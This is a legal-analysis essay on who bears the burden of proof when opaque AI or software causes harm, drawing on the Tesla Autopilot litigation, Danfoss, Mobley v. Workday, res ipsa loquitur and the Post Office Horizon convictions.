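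The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against the company or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Because the data had survived, they relied on the rules on disobeying court orders, which allow a judge to treat disputed facts as established. Sanctions this severe normally require wilful disobedience or bad faith. Bloom found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld anything. The plaintiffs also had all the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs the search had caused the plaintiffs.

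Until the experts opened the car's computer, Tesla looked just like a company that had no evidence to produce. The police happened to have a second copy of the data. A patient injured by a medication agent may have no such copy, because the hospital records only the doses the agent sent.

The plaintiffs therefore went to trial with the data but without the finding of defect they had asked for. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, as Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants the verdict thrown out, lists the case as pending on its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages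 Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

Judges do sometimes find intent. In October 2025, a Florida state judge ruled in another case against Tesla that the company had deliberately disregarded two orders to produce test documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages four days before the hearing.

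### Who has access to the evidence

Nobody knows how often developers lose or withhold such data. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) give the fullest account of the disputes in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They examined 13 cases or groups of cases about AI and simpler automated systems, recording what the challengers asked for, what they got and how the other side resisted. They started with cases they knew or found in a casebook and news reports, then looked for more by following citations and using AI-assisted legal search.

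They describe a "Catch-22" in which a court wants reasons before it orders access to a system, but the challenger cannot give good reasons without access. In a race discrimination suit against the insurer State Farm, for example, the first stage of disclosure covered only which automated tools the company used. Its lawyers objected to questions about how the tools worked because that stage did not cover them. State Farm then asked the court to decide, from that limited evidence, whether the plaintiffs could sue as a group. The court refused and ordered the second stage to go ahead.

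Their most systematic evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A New Jersey court that ordered it noted that the developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. The court also knew that an audit of a similar program's code had exposed an error that earlier validation had missed.

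A hand-picked sample can't show how common these barriers are, and it probably over-represents cases where the parties fought over access. The TrueAllele count is less open to that objection, but it covers only one program, which is not a neural network, and only trials where the accused was challenging the prosecution's evidence. Some challengers in the wider sample did well. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho obtained the training data, variable weights and individual results of a tool that had cut their care budgets.

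The study nevertheless solidly supports the premise that developers have the best access to evidence. It lists seven advantages they usually hold: the model, the data, the internal documents, the usage logs, the expertise, the computing power and the infrastructure. But Cen and colleagues propose giving challengers better access and leaving the burden of proof where it is. Under their test, a court would first ask whether the challenger could prove the claim with the developer's access but not without it. It would then weigh the benefit of the requested access against the risk to the developer, using the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim as the benchmark. Finally, the developer could offer a substitute that served the challenger equally well. Judges would struggle to quantify benefit and risk, but the order of the questions is useful even without numbers. In the medication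 case as originally described, the test would stop at the first question, because even the developer can't tell from its own access whether the agent was defective.

### Refusal, lost records, neglect and ignorance again

An adverse inference is most appropriate when a developer refuses to disclose evidence. If its engineers have traced the overdose to bad training data, the developer is in the goldsmith's position, since it has the evidence and knows what it shows. A court would normally order disclosure first and penalise the developer if it disobeyed. In the European Union, courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. Cen and colleagues would even let a developer that values secrecy enough accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. That seems fair, provided the inference is strong enough to replace what the patient would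 have found.

When records are missing, what a court may conclude depends on when and why they were lost. A developer that deletes its logs after thirty days had to stop the deletion if the hospital reported the overdose the next morning, because a lawsuit was then foreseeable. If the developer carelessly let the deletion continue, the court could order measures to repair the harm from the loss but could not draw an adverse inference, which would require proof that the developer meant to keep the logs from the patient. If nobody told the developer about the overdose until the second month, it probably broke no duty to the court. A separate record-keeping law would not automatically change this, according to the drafting committee's note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces.

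Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI kept deleting records of ChatGPT's output for almost a year after *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, despite a letter asking it to preserve them. In May 2025, a judge ordered the company to keep them. Each day, Canadian immigration officials deleted the spreadsheets they used to process visa applications. The judge in one case said this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order any change.

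An adverse inference is harder to draw from neglect, because a developer that never investigated has no findings to hide. The plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* asked for the tool's accuracy and bias tests and learned that the state had never run any. In a hiring discrimination case, the software company Workday said it had no data evaluating one of its screening tools for bias, and the court accepted this even though a company fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias.

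A court has some reason to draw an inference from a developer's failure to investigate if investigating would have been easy. In the example where hospitals value a silent developer's agent at 1/3, a developer that tests privately can publish any result above 1/3 and withhold the rest. Its agent is then worth 5/9 to hospitals on average, so a developer that doesn't test gives up 2/9. It may have done so because testing was too expensive, or because it feared that bad results would get out. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies people who privately choose whether to become informed. But a court reasoning this way learns what the developer expected to find, and that expectation may be wrong. The court has a stronger basis if the developer had a duty to investigate, for example under a contract or a regulator's order. The patient can then prove the breach, which may show carelessness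 whatever an investigation would have found.

If a developer really can't explain its system, as in the original medication case, a court can't infer from the lack of an explanation that one would hurt the developer. But ignorance is hard to prove. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) describes a market in which uninformed managers can set themselves apart by publicly spending money, but they must spend everything their firm would otherwise be worth so that nobody gains by imitating them. A developer can do better by paying independent experts to examine the model, which makes its ignorance more believable and may also produce an explanation.

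### The choice to build an unexplainable system

Supporters of shifting the burden reply that the developer chose to build and sell a system it could not explain, and that it should not benefit from that choice.

A developer's choice to build an agent that nobody can explain supports an inference that the agent is defective only if developers of defective agents make that choice more often than developers of sound ones. At present they can hardly do so, since almost everyone who builds a capable agent uses neural networks that nobody fully understands. If 99% of defective agents and 99% of sound ones are unexplainable, learning that an agent is unexplainable doesn't change the odds that it is defective.

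The answer could change where a simpler system would do the job. Suppose half of all careful developers would choose a simple dosing program they could explain, and no careless ones would. Choosing a neural network would then double the odds that the developer was careless. That is real evidence, but it concerns how the developer designs products in general, and the patient would still have to show that the design caused this overdose. The goldsmith's jury did not need this further link, because the goldsmith had seen the stones whose value was in dispute.

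The reply is much stronger as an argument about who should bear a risk. The developer chose to take the risk and earns money from it, while the patient may not even have known that software was setting the dose. Courts can act on these considerations without claiming to know what happened. When teachers in Houston challenged performance scores produced by a secret algorithm, their expert could not reproduce the scores even with special access to the code. According to Cen and colleagues, the judge reasoned that if a public body bases such serious decisions on secret algorithms in breach of due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. He did not infer that the scores were wrong. The school district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. Discrimination law has used a related approach, under which an opaque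 pay system can shift the burden to the employer.

The label also matters to the developer, which can defeat an adverse inference by giving an innocent reason for its silence, such as thorough records showing that it investigated and found no explanation. Under a rule that allocates the risk to the developer, those records would show only that it sincerely didn't know, and it would lose unless it could prove the agent safe. Such a rule therefore has to be justified by fairness or by its effects, since the developer's silence proves nothing about the dose.

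## Opacity as a ground for shifting the burden in discrimination law

European courts have put the burden of persuasion on employers with opaque pay systems since 1989. The European Court of Justice thought that workers could not enforce their right to equal pay if employers could keep their pay criteria to themselves. This reasoning does not depend on an employer's silence proving anything.

### The *Danfoss* case

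Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same wage group the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew their pay but not how the company had set it. The law report, ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), describes the criteria as known only to the employer.

The office workers' union went to a Danish arbitration board with pay figures for 157 workers, which showed that men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The gap might have come from discrimination or from the men having more training or longer service, and the union couldn't tell which without knowing how Danfoss had set each pay supplement. The board asked the European Court which side had to prove its case.

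Dawson quotes the Court's answer in *Proving Discrimination*. Women can compare only average pay under such an opaque system, and they would have no effective way to enforce their right unless that comparison shifted the burden. Danfoss therefore had to prove that its pay practice was not discriminatory. The Court added that the company would have to show how it had applied its criteria, which would make the system transparent.

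The burden shifted only because two conditions held. In the passage quoted in *Proving discrimination* (Sand, 2021), the pay system must be "totally lacking in transparency", and a female worker must show that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. Opacity alone would not have shifted the burden to an employer that paid men and women equally on average.

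The Court also held that an employer could justify supplements for flexible hours or training by showing that these mattered for the work. The employer did not normally have to justify paying more for long service, although a later case, which Lexnet's *Jurisprudence of the European Union* treats as a refinement of *Danfoss*, lets a worker challenge this with evidence that discrimination is likely. The Court was stricter about supplements for the quality of work. If these systematically favoured men, that alone was enough to condemn the practice. The Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so the employer must have misapplied the criterion.

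Strong statistics can shift the burden even when nothing is secret. In *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri*, a 1995 case about piecework at a porcelain factory, the Court considered two jobs of equal value, one done almost entirely by women and the other mostly by men. If significant statistics show an appreciable difference in pay, the employer must justify it. Opacity therefore played a limited part in *Danfoss*. Because of it, the women did not have to produce detailed evidence they had no way to obtain, but they still had to show a difference in pay.

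### Silence and broken duties of disclosure

A 1997 directive wrote the *Danfoss* approach into legislation on sex discrimination, and later directives extended it to race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The employer must then prove that there was no discrimination, so the burden of persuasion shifts as well as the burden of production.

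The facts must show more than a possibility of discrimination. In Dawson's example, an applicant who can prove only that the job went to somebody of a different age has not shown enough. If she could also show that she was better qualified than that person and otherwise similar, and the employer offered no explanation, a court could presume discrimination.

Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice to a German company for the same kind of job. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else, or on what criteria. In *Meister* (2012), the European Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count a complete refusal to provide it among the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination. The court could also consider her undisputed qualifications and the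 two rejections without an interview.

This resembles adverse inference, but less has to be inferred from the silence. It only needs to help the claimant raise a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut. Dawson describes a similar use of silence in a Bulgarian case. An electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, instead of at the normal 1.7 metres. The company blamed tampering, and when the court asked for evidence, it replied that the tampering was common knowledge. The European Court said the national court could take this failure to provide evidence into account.

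The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 goes further. It requires employers to tell workers how they set pay, to answer requests for average pay by sex and, if they are large enough, to report their pay gaps. Under Article 18, an employer that has not met these duties must prove that it did not discriminate, and the worker need not first produce statistical evidence of discrimination. The burden does not shift if the employer proves that its breach was "manifestly unintentional and of a minor character". Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, though the Dutch government had said it would need until 2027.

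Article 18 comes closest to the proposal for AI, because a lack of transparency can shift the burden of persuasion by itself. But the burden shifts only if the employer has broken a duty it could have met, since it knows what it pays people and can calculate the averages. A law that required AI developers to keep records and publish test results could work in the same way. Many developers could not meet a duty to supply a mechanistic explanation, however, because nobody has one for their systems.

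### Algorithms at work and the right to reasons

Companies now also use software to assign work and rate workers, a practice lawyers call algorithmic management. On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna applied the rules on discrimination to one such system, used by the food delivery company Deliveroo. Its riders in Italy booked shifts in an order that depended partly on their reliability scores. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift, or failed to log in for it, could lose points whatever the reason. Three trade unions argued that this penalised riders for going on strike.

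Under Italian law, Deliveroo had to disprove discrimination once the unions showed facts that suggested it. The company did not show how its algorithm calculated the scores, and the judge held this against Deliveroo. She also found that the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to, because it made exceptions for some injuries and for faults in its app. She ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000.

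The cancellation rule was enough to suggest discrimination, so nobody had to understand the algorithm. Deliveroo also did not argue that its scores were impossible to explain. The case is therefore a good precedent against companies that refuse to explain their systems, but it is much less relevant to companies that are unable to explain them.

A right to an explanation does not itself shift any burden of proof. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit too poor. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The European Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency might satisfy the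 duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

The woman asked for the reasons for one output, which a company can often find by changing the inputs and running the system again. A developer with no mechanistic explanation might therefore still be able to comply. If it did not comply, a court could order it to answer and a regulator could fine it, but its failure would not prove that her credit was good or that the refusal was discriminatory. Conversely, an employer like Danfoss might give every worker a clear reason for her pay supplement and still have to justify the pay gap between men and women. Article 18 joins the two kinds of rule by shifting the burden of proof as a penalty for failing to disclose.

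### A presumption of AI malfunction

Hiller and Sewell, two American legal scholars, proposed in 2025 that US courts adopt a rebuttable presumption that an AI system has malfunctioned. It would apply if the system:

1. is an advanced AI system;
2. is opaque;
3. makes consequential decisions about individuals.

A court would then presume that the system was biased or flawed unless the developer or vendor rebutted this. Hiller and Sewell want whoever can best explain a decision to have the duty to do so, and they present the right of rebuttal as a way to preserve the benefits of AI.

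They apply the idea to a pending hiring case based on disparate impact, where a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if unintentionally. An applicant normally must prove that a particular practice caused the disadvantage. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under the proposal, the presumption of malfunction would lead to a presumption of disparate impact, relieving the applicant of the hardest part of the case.

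American law already makes a smaller allowance for opacity. If an applicant shows that the parts of a hiring process cannot be separated for analysis, the Civil Rights Act lets the court treat the whole process as a single practice. The applicant must still prove the disparity, as in *Danfoss*. Hiller and Sewell would replace that requirement with a test of whether the decision was important.

One argument for shifting the burden relies on the US Supreme Court's use of presumptions to reflect common sense and probability, to be fair, to save courts' time and to deal with facts that nobody can know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities fraud case, thousands of investors could hardly prove that each had relied on a company's false statement when trading shares. The Court let judges presume that they had, because in an efficient market the share price reflects what companies say publicly.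 The company could rebut this by showing that its statement had not affected the price, and in 2021 the Court confirmed that the company bore the burden of persuasion on that point.

But the investors in such cases must first prove facts that make their reliance likely, such as an efficient market and a public statement. High stakes do not make bias likely in the same way, and neither does opacity, since fair systems can be opaque too. To defend the presumption as a matter of probability, Hiller and Sewell would need evidence that systems of this kind are usually biased. The argument from fairness is stronger, because an applicant who sees only a rejection cannot be expected to find the fault.

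The presumption would be weak in federal court, where it would normally shift only the burden of production and a vendor could defeat it with a respectable bias study.

A vendor may be able to rebut the presumption without explaining how its tool works. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* argues that opacity makes it impossible to detect whether a model is using protected characteristics. That may be true of the model's inner workings, but its results are easier to check. Suppose a screening tool recommends 200 of 1,000 applicants under forty and 190 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants over forty. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the vendor would have good evidence against disparate impact even if it couldn't explain the rankings. If the tool recommended only 120 of the older applicants, chance would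 be a very poor explanation, and the applicants would not need the presumption.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Such figures can be hard to obtain, as the best-known American case on AI hiring software shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that it acted as their agent.

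An agent normally works under the control of whoever appoints it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) notes that employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules, but argues that Workday can still be their agent because they have handed it part of the decision and can override results, change the settings or end the contract. On this view, liability should depend on who effectively decides, so a vendor that only supplied a searchable database would not be liable. In July 2024, at an early stage of the case against Workday, Judge Rita Lin accepted the agency theory. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and let the disparate impact claims continue.

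In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, in the summer of 2026 Workday failed to remove the claims under California law, and Lin refused it an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Such private lawsuits have become more important because in April 2025, as Chang recounts, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

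No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. *What the Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records* (Sharma, 2026) describes a May 2026 order about the evidence. The court found that attorney-client privilege protected some of Workday's bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday legally controlled it. It did order Workday to produce certain documents relevant to what the company might have known about demographic disparities.

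On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not contain it, and gave no opinion on causation. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

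That last comparison is weak evidence either way. Most applications end in rejection or silence, and a disparate impact claim depends on whether older applicants fare worse than younger ones with the same qualifications. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. They might satisfy the first *Danfoss* condition, because they cannot see how the software ranks people, but according to Workday they lack the statistical comparison that the second requires.

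A presumption like Hiller and Sewell's would help them with this. Workday would have to produce evidence that its tools do not disadvantage older people, and it might have to choose between keeping its test results privileged and using them in its defence. But the presumption would not show that the software had scored a particular applicant, or that the software rather than a recruiter had turned him down. Sharma notes that a vendor can pass a bias audit of a whole population and still be unable to reconstruct one decision. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

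### How far the analogy reaches

The Court's main reason in *Danfoss* also applies to safety. The patient injured by the medication agent has a right to compensation for a defective product, but that right is of little use if she must prove a defect that nobody outside the developer can look for. European product liability law also has a presumption for technically complex products.

The *Danfoss* conditions would not help every patient. Suppose hospitals using the agent recorded 30 serious dosing errors per million orders, while similar hospitals without it recorded 10. A patient could point to the system's opacity and a statistical sign of harm, and it would be reasonable to ask the developer to show that something else, such as sicker patients or better reporting, explained the difference. If the hospitals using the agent recorded only five errors per million, an overdose on one ward would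 be poor evidence that the system was less safe than working without it, however opaque it was. The patient might still have a good claim on other grounds, because a tenfold overdose can be a defect even in a product that is safe on average.

The analogy is weaker in that a developer may be less able than Danfoss to remove the opacity. Danfoss knew its criteria, so shifting the burden gave it a reason to reveal them. If it had found them too muddled to defend, it could have written clearer ones at modest cost and kept making the same products. A developer that has investigated thoroughly and found no explanation has nothing more to reveal, and it may have no explainable substitute that works as well.

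How much this matters depends on how well the substitute performs. If the neural network made 10 serious errors per million orders and a dosing program with fully explainable rules made 40, a legal rule that drove developers to the simpler program would cause 30 more errors per million. If the program made 11, patients would lose very little and would gain a system whose faults engineers could trace. Supporters of shifting the burden have a strong case in situations like the second, because the developer chose an opacity that it could have avoided with little loss of safety.

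Hiring is closer to *Danfoss* than medicine is, because an employer that cannot defend an opaque ranking has a practical alternative to using it. According to Workday, each customer switches on and configures the disputed features for itself, and the hundreds of employers in the plaintiffs' declarations that had not done so evidently filled their jobs anyway. Going without the software does not guarantee a fair result, since recruiters have biases of their own.

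The consequences of losing also differ. An employer that fails to justify its pay system owes its workers money, and a developer that lost a lawsuit after an injury would also owe compensation. The developer could keep selling a useful agent if the income covered the claims. If it fails to persuade a review board, however, the agent stays out of use, and some of the harm falls on patients who would have done better with it. *Danfoss* is therefore a better precedent for shifting the burden in compensation claims than in decisions about whether to allow a system's release.

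## Unexplained accidents: presuming a fault or presuming that the machine works

American courts already help some people who cannot explain how their injuries happened, even without a finding that the defendant hid anything or the statistics that *Danfoss* required. Under res ipsa loquitur, a jury may infer carelessness from the accident itself, as with the flour barrel that fell on Mr Byrne in Liverpool. Under the malfunction doctrine, it may infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody can say what the defect was. English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that computers work correctly unless somebody gives a reason to doubt it.

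### What the injured person has to prove

The requirements of res ipsa loquitur vary from state to state. In Illinois, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Zurbriggen v. Twin Hill Acquisition, Inc.*, the claimant must prove that the kind of event that injured her ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, and that whatever injured her was under the defendant's exclusive control.

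Most courts reserve res ipsa for negligence, so people claiming that a product was defective rely on the malfunction doctrine instead. They must show that the product malfunctioned during proper use, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. They must also show that nobody had altered or misused the product after it left the defendant's control in a way that probably caused the malfunction. The leading Illinois case, *Tweedy v. Wright Ford Sales* (1976), concerned a car whose brakes failed for no apparent reason. No expert testified that the brakes had been defective when the car left the manufacturer, but the Illinois Supreme Court let the claim proceed. A later court did not expect claimants to rule out fanciful causes.

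Neither rule normally compels a jury to find for the claimant, although a few states turn res ipsa into a rebuttable presumption, according to Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019). The malfunction doctrine gives the claimant a prima facie case, enough evidence to support a verdict for her if the other side offers nothing better. She can therefore win without explaining the accident, but she still bears the burden of persuasion.

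Rateb Khouri lost a modern case similar to Byrne's for that reason. Several bottles fell from a cooler shelf in a CVS pharmacy, hit him and knocked him over. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Negligence-Doctrine of Res Ipsa Loquitur* (2026) reports that both the pharmacy's staff and outside drinks suppliers stocked the coolers, and that the suppliers were responsible for most of the products. FindLaw reports that the court twice refused to rule for CVS on the negligence claim before trial. But after a trial without a jury, the judge found that Khouri had not proved negligence.

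### When an accident is evidence of carelessness

Whether an event "ordinarily" involves negligence depends on how probable negligence is once the event has happened, not on how rare the event is. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and all developers' medication agents handle the same number of orders. Careless developers' agents order a tenfold overdose 20 times per million orders, and careful developers' agents do so once. Careless developers then account for 20 of every 29 overdoses, or 69%, and a jury could reasonably infer carelessness. If careful developers' agents instead make the error five times per million orders, careless developers account for only 20 of every 65 overdoses, or 31%, so an overdose is more likely to have come from a careful developer even though it is still very rare.

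People know roughly how rarely barrels fall out of well-run warehouses, but nobody has comparable experience with medication agents. Neural networks also make some mistakes however carefully their developers train and test them. The patient would therefore struggle to show that such an overdose ordinarily involves negligence, especially if the developer produced good test records.

The patient would do better with the malfunction doctrine, because it concerns whether the product was defective, not whether the developer was careful. The closest precedent in the *Zurbriggen* opinion is an Illinois case in which a skin patch released a lethal dose of the painkiller fentanyl and the court presumed that the patch was defective. The medication agent also delivered far too much of a drug, and its logs rule out a mistake in the prescription. The patient would still have to account for any changes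 the hospital had made to the agent's settings.

The developer would point to its thousands of correct reruns. These show that the error is rare, but a rare fault can still make a product defective. The developer might also suggest that something outside the agent caused the error, such as a passing hardware fault in the hospital's computers. If the jury thought a defect more likely than not, the patient would win even though nobody had explained the overdose. The doctrine also makes an undecided jury less likely, because it allows jurors to treat the failure itself as evidence.

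### Casey's argument

Casey thinks this old way of reasoning can settle most accidents involving robots, a word he uses for software as well as machines. Other scholars had feared that claimants would need to find a fault in millions of lines of code. Casey compares opaque software to the dealer's warehouse. The court did not need to know what had happened inside to infer that somebody there had been careless.

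Casey adds that robots often leave better evidence than warehouses do. A self-driving car has to sense its surroundings to drive, so it records the moments before a crash in great detail. California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision. He counts 86 collisions between 2014 and September 2018 in which the car was driving itself, and says investigators assigned blame in all of them without examining the software.

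In 84 of the 86 cases, however, the investigators did not blame the automated system. The reports are good evidence that logs can show when a human driver caused a collision with an automated vehicle, but the other two cases are little evidence of how well the method can establish a developer's fault. Traffic law also made the investigators' task easier, because it specifies what a driver should have done. The written prescription provides a similar standard in the medication case. An agent that recommends treatments would be harder to judge, since a patient can get worse after good advice.

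Casey also covers accidents whose cause is unknown. The injured person would make a prima facie case, and the manufacturer could reply with evidence that cleared it. If it had none, the jury could make the manufacturer bear the loss, since it has more money and expertise. Casey expects this to force manufacturers to disclose information. It probably would if the developer were hiding the cause or had not looked for it, but not if the developer had investigated thoroughly and found nothing.

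The exclusive control requirement is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Casey cites the legal scholar William Prosser's example of a car whose axle breaks while the driver is in control, yet the natural suspect is the company that supplied it. It is better to ask whether the evidence sufficiently rules out everyone else. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers and updates it remotely has more control than most manufacturers do after a sale. If a hospital configures the agent and connects it to another company's pump, the case looks more like Khouri's.

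Casey warns against judging robots by human standards. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. The local police chief at first blamed her, saying that no human driver could have reacted in time. But the car had sensors that do not depend on visible light, and investigators later blamed Uber. Whether an accident is evidence of fault therefore depends on what the system should have been able to do.

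### Known risks and doubtful causes

Some injuries happen even when a product works as intended. In *Black v. DJO Global* (2021), electrode pads burned a patient during electrical stimulation therapy. According to the manual, users had reported burns under the electrodes. The Idaho Supreme Court held that a known risk of this kind was not a malfunction, so a jury could not infer a defect from the burns.

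Under this ruling, a developer would have a weak argument if it relied on having warned hospitals that its agent occasionally orders the wrong dose. Electrodes can burn skin even when they work properly, but an agent that orders ten times the prescribed dose has failed to do what it was built to do. The developer could argue more convincingly that any neural network has a small error rate when it works normally. If a court accepted this, the patient could no longer rely on the overdose alone and would need evidence that the agent made more errors than it should.

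The *Zurbriggen* case was about uniforms that Twin Hill made for American Airlines. After the airline introduced them in 2016, hundreds of employees complained of rashes, itchy eyes and breathing problems, and some said they reacted even when they were only near colleagues who wore them. An outside laboratory and a federal agency tested the uniforms without finding a likely cause. The trial judge excluded the employees' two experts because their methods were unreliable. The employees then argued that their symptoms were themselves evidence of a defect.

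On 16 June 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected the argument. The uniforms had not broken or malfunctioned in any ordinary sense, and the employees' differing medical conditions might explain their symptoms. Twin Hill had long since given up control of the uniforms, and many had been washed and worn before anyone tested them. More fundamentally, the malfunction doctrine helps a claimant prove a defect, but she still has to prove that the product caused her injury. In *When the Thing Does Not Speak*, published by the Washington Legal Foundation, Dennis (2026) welcomes the decision, arguing that a wider rule would let claimants avoid proving causation.

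This would not be an obstacle for a patient who had a serious bleed hours after receiving ten times her dose of a blood thinner. But suppose the agent adjusted her dose slightly every day for months while her health declined. The cause might be her illness, her other medicines, or the agent. She would be in much the same position as the airline's employees, and the agent's opacity would not help her.

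### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that harm caused by AI is not in itself a malfunction. He is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, which began in 2024 and was still under way when his article appeared. The institute's Restatements summarise American case law and often influence judges. The article gives his own view and does not bind the institute or the courts.

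Geistfeld criticizes the institute's current Restatement on products, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This works well for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If it does so but the passenger is hurt anyway, it has not malfunctioned. But AI developers tend to define safety measures by their goals, such as "do not crash". They intend the safe outcome itself, so every crash departs from their intention and counts as a malfunction, however carefully they designed the system. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax", because developers that add safety measures become liable whenever the measures fail.

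Suppose a developer could add a check that stops 90 of every 100 dangerous doses. Without the check, 100 patients suffer harm, and each has to prove that a safer design was available. If only one in twenty succeeds, the developer pays five. With the check, ten patients suffer harm, but each can point to a malfunction, so the developer pays all ten. The developer would therefore save money by leaving the check out. This incentive disappears if design claims usually succeed. When a check is cheap and well known, leaving it out is likely to be a defect, and the developer might have to pay for all 90 injuries the check would have prevented.

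Geistfeld would return to a test from the institute's 1965 Restatement, under which a product malfunctions if it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to remove every risk, so an injury would not automatically prove a malfunction.

He is right that intention is a poor test for AI. That test could also be too lenient, since a developer might say it intended its agent to do whatever the trained network computed, and then no error would ever be a malfunction. His own test is hard to apply because it depends on what people expect. The patient probably never saw the warning. The hospital may have accepted a stated rate of one wrong order in 200,000, but accepting that errors will occur is different from expecting a tenfold overdose on a particular night. Car makers know that a few sets of brakes will fail, and courts still infer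 a defect when they do. The patient has a strong case if the test concerns the single event, but if it concerns the error rate, she needs figures that the developer holds, because one overdose is little evidence of the rate. The definition of a malfunction matters in Europe too, because the European Union's new product liability rules presume a defect after an obvious malfunction.

### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

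English law once put the burden on whoever relied on a computer. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted a computer-produced document admitted as evidence of what it stated had to show that the computer had been working properly, apart from any faults that did not affect the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

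The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this safeguard in 1997, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), anyone who can show that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden back to the party relying on it. This is hard to show without access to the system.

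The Post Office's prosecutions show how hard it can be to rebut the presumption that a machine works. Its branches used Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, and when Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon's figures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The software was faulty, and Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

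The presumption was only part of the cause. The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence about Horizon, and a different presumption might not have prevented those failures. But the presumption let prosecutors rely on Horizon's figures without first showing that the system worked. Researchers at Probable Futures, a project linked to Northumbria University, stress that the subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption, and want prosecutors and software developers to have to prove that a system is reliable.

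The rise in convictions was also a warning sign, and noticing it required no access to the code. Mayer Brown counts only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The rate then rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Prosecutors may have believed that the new software was catching thieves whom the old methods had missed, but such a jump was still a good reason to test the software. However, each court saw only its own case, and a subpostmaster accused of stealing from one branch could not easily have noticed the pattern.

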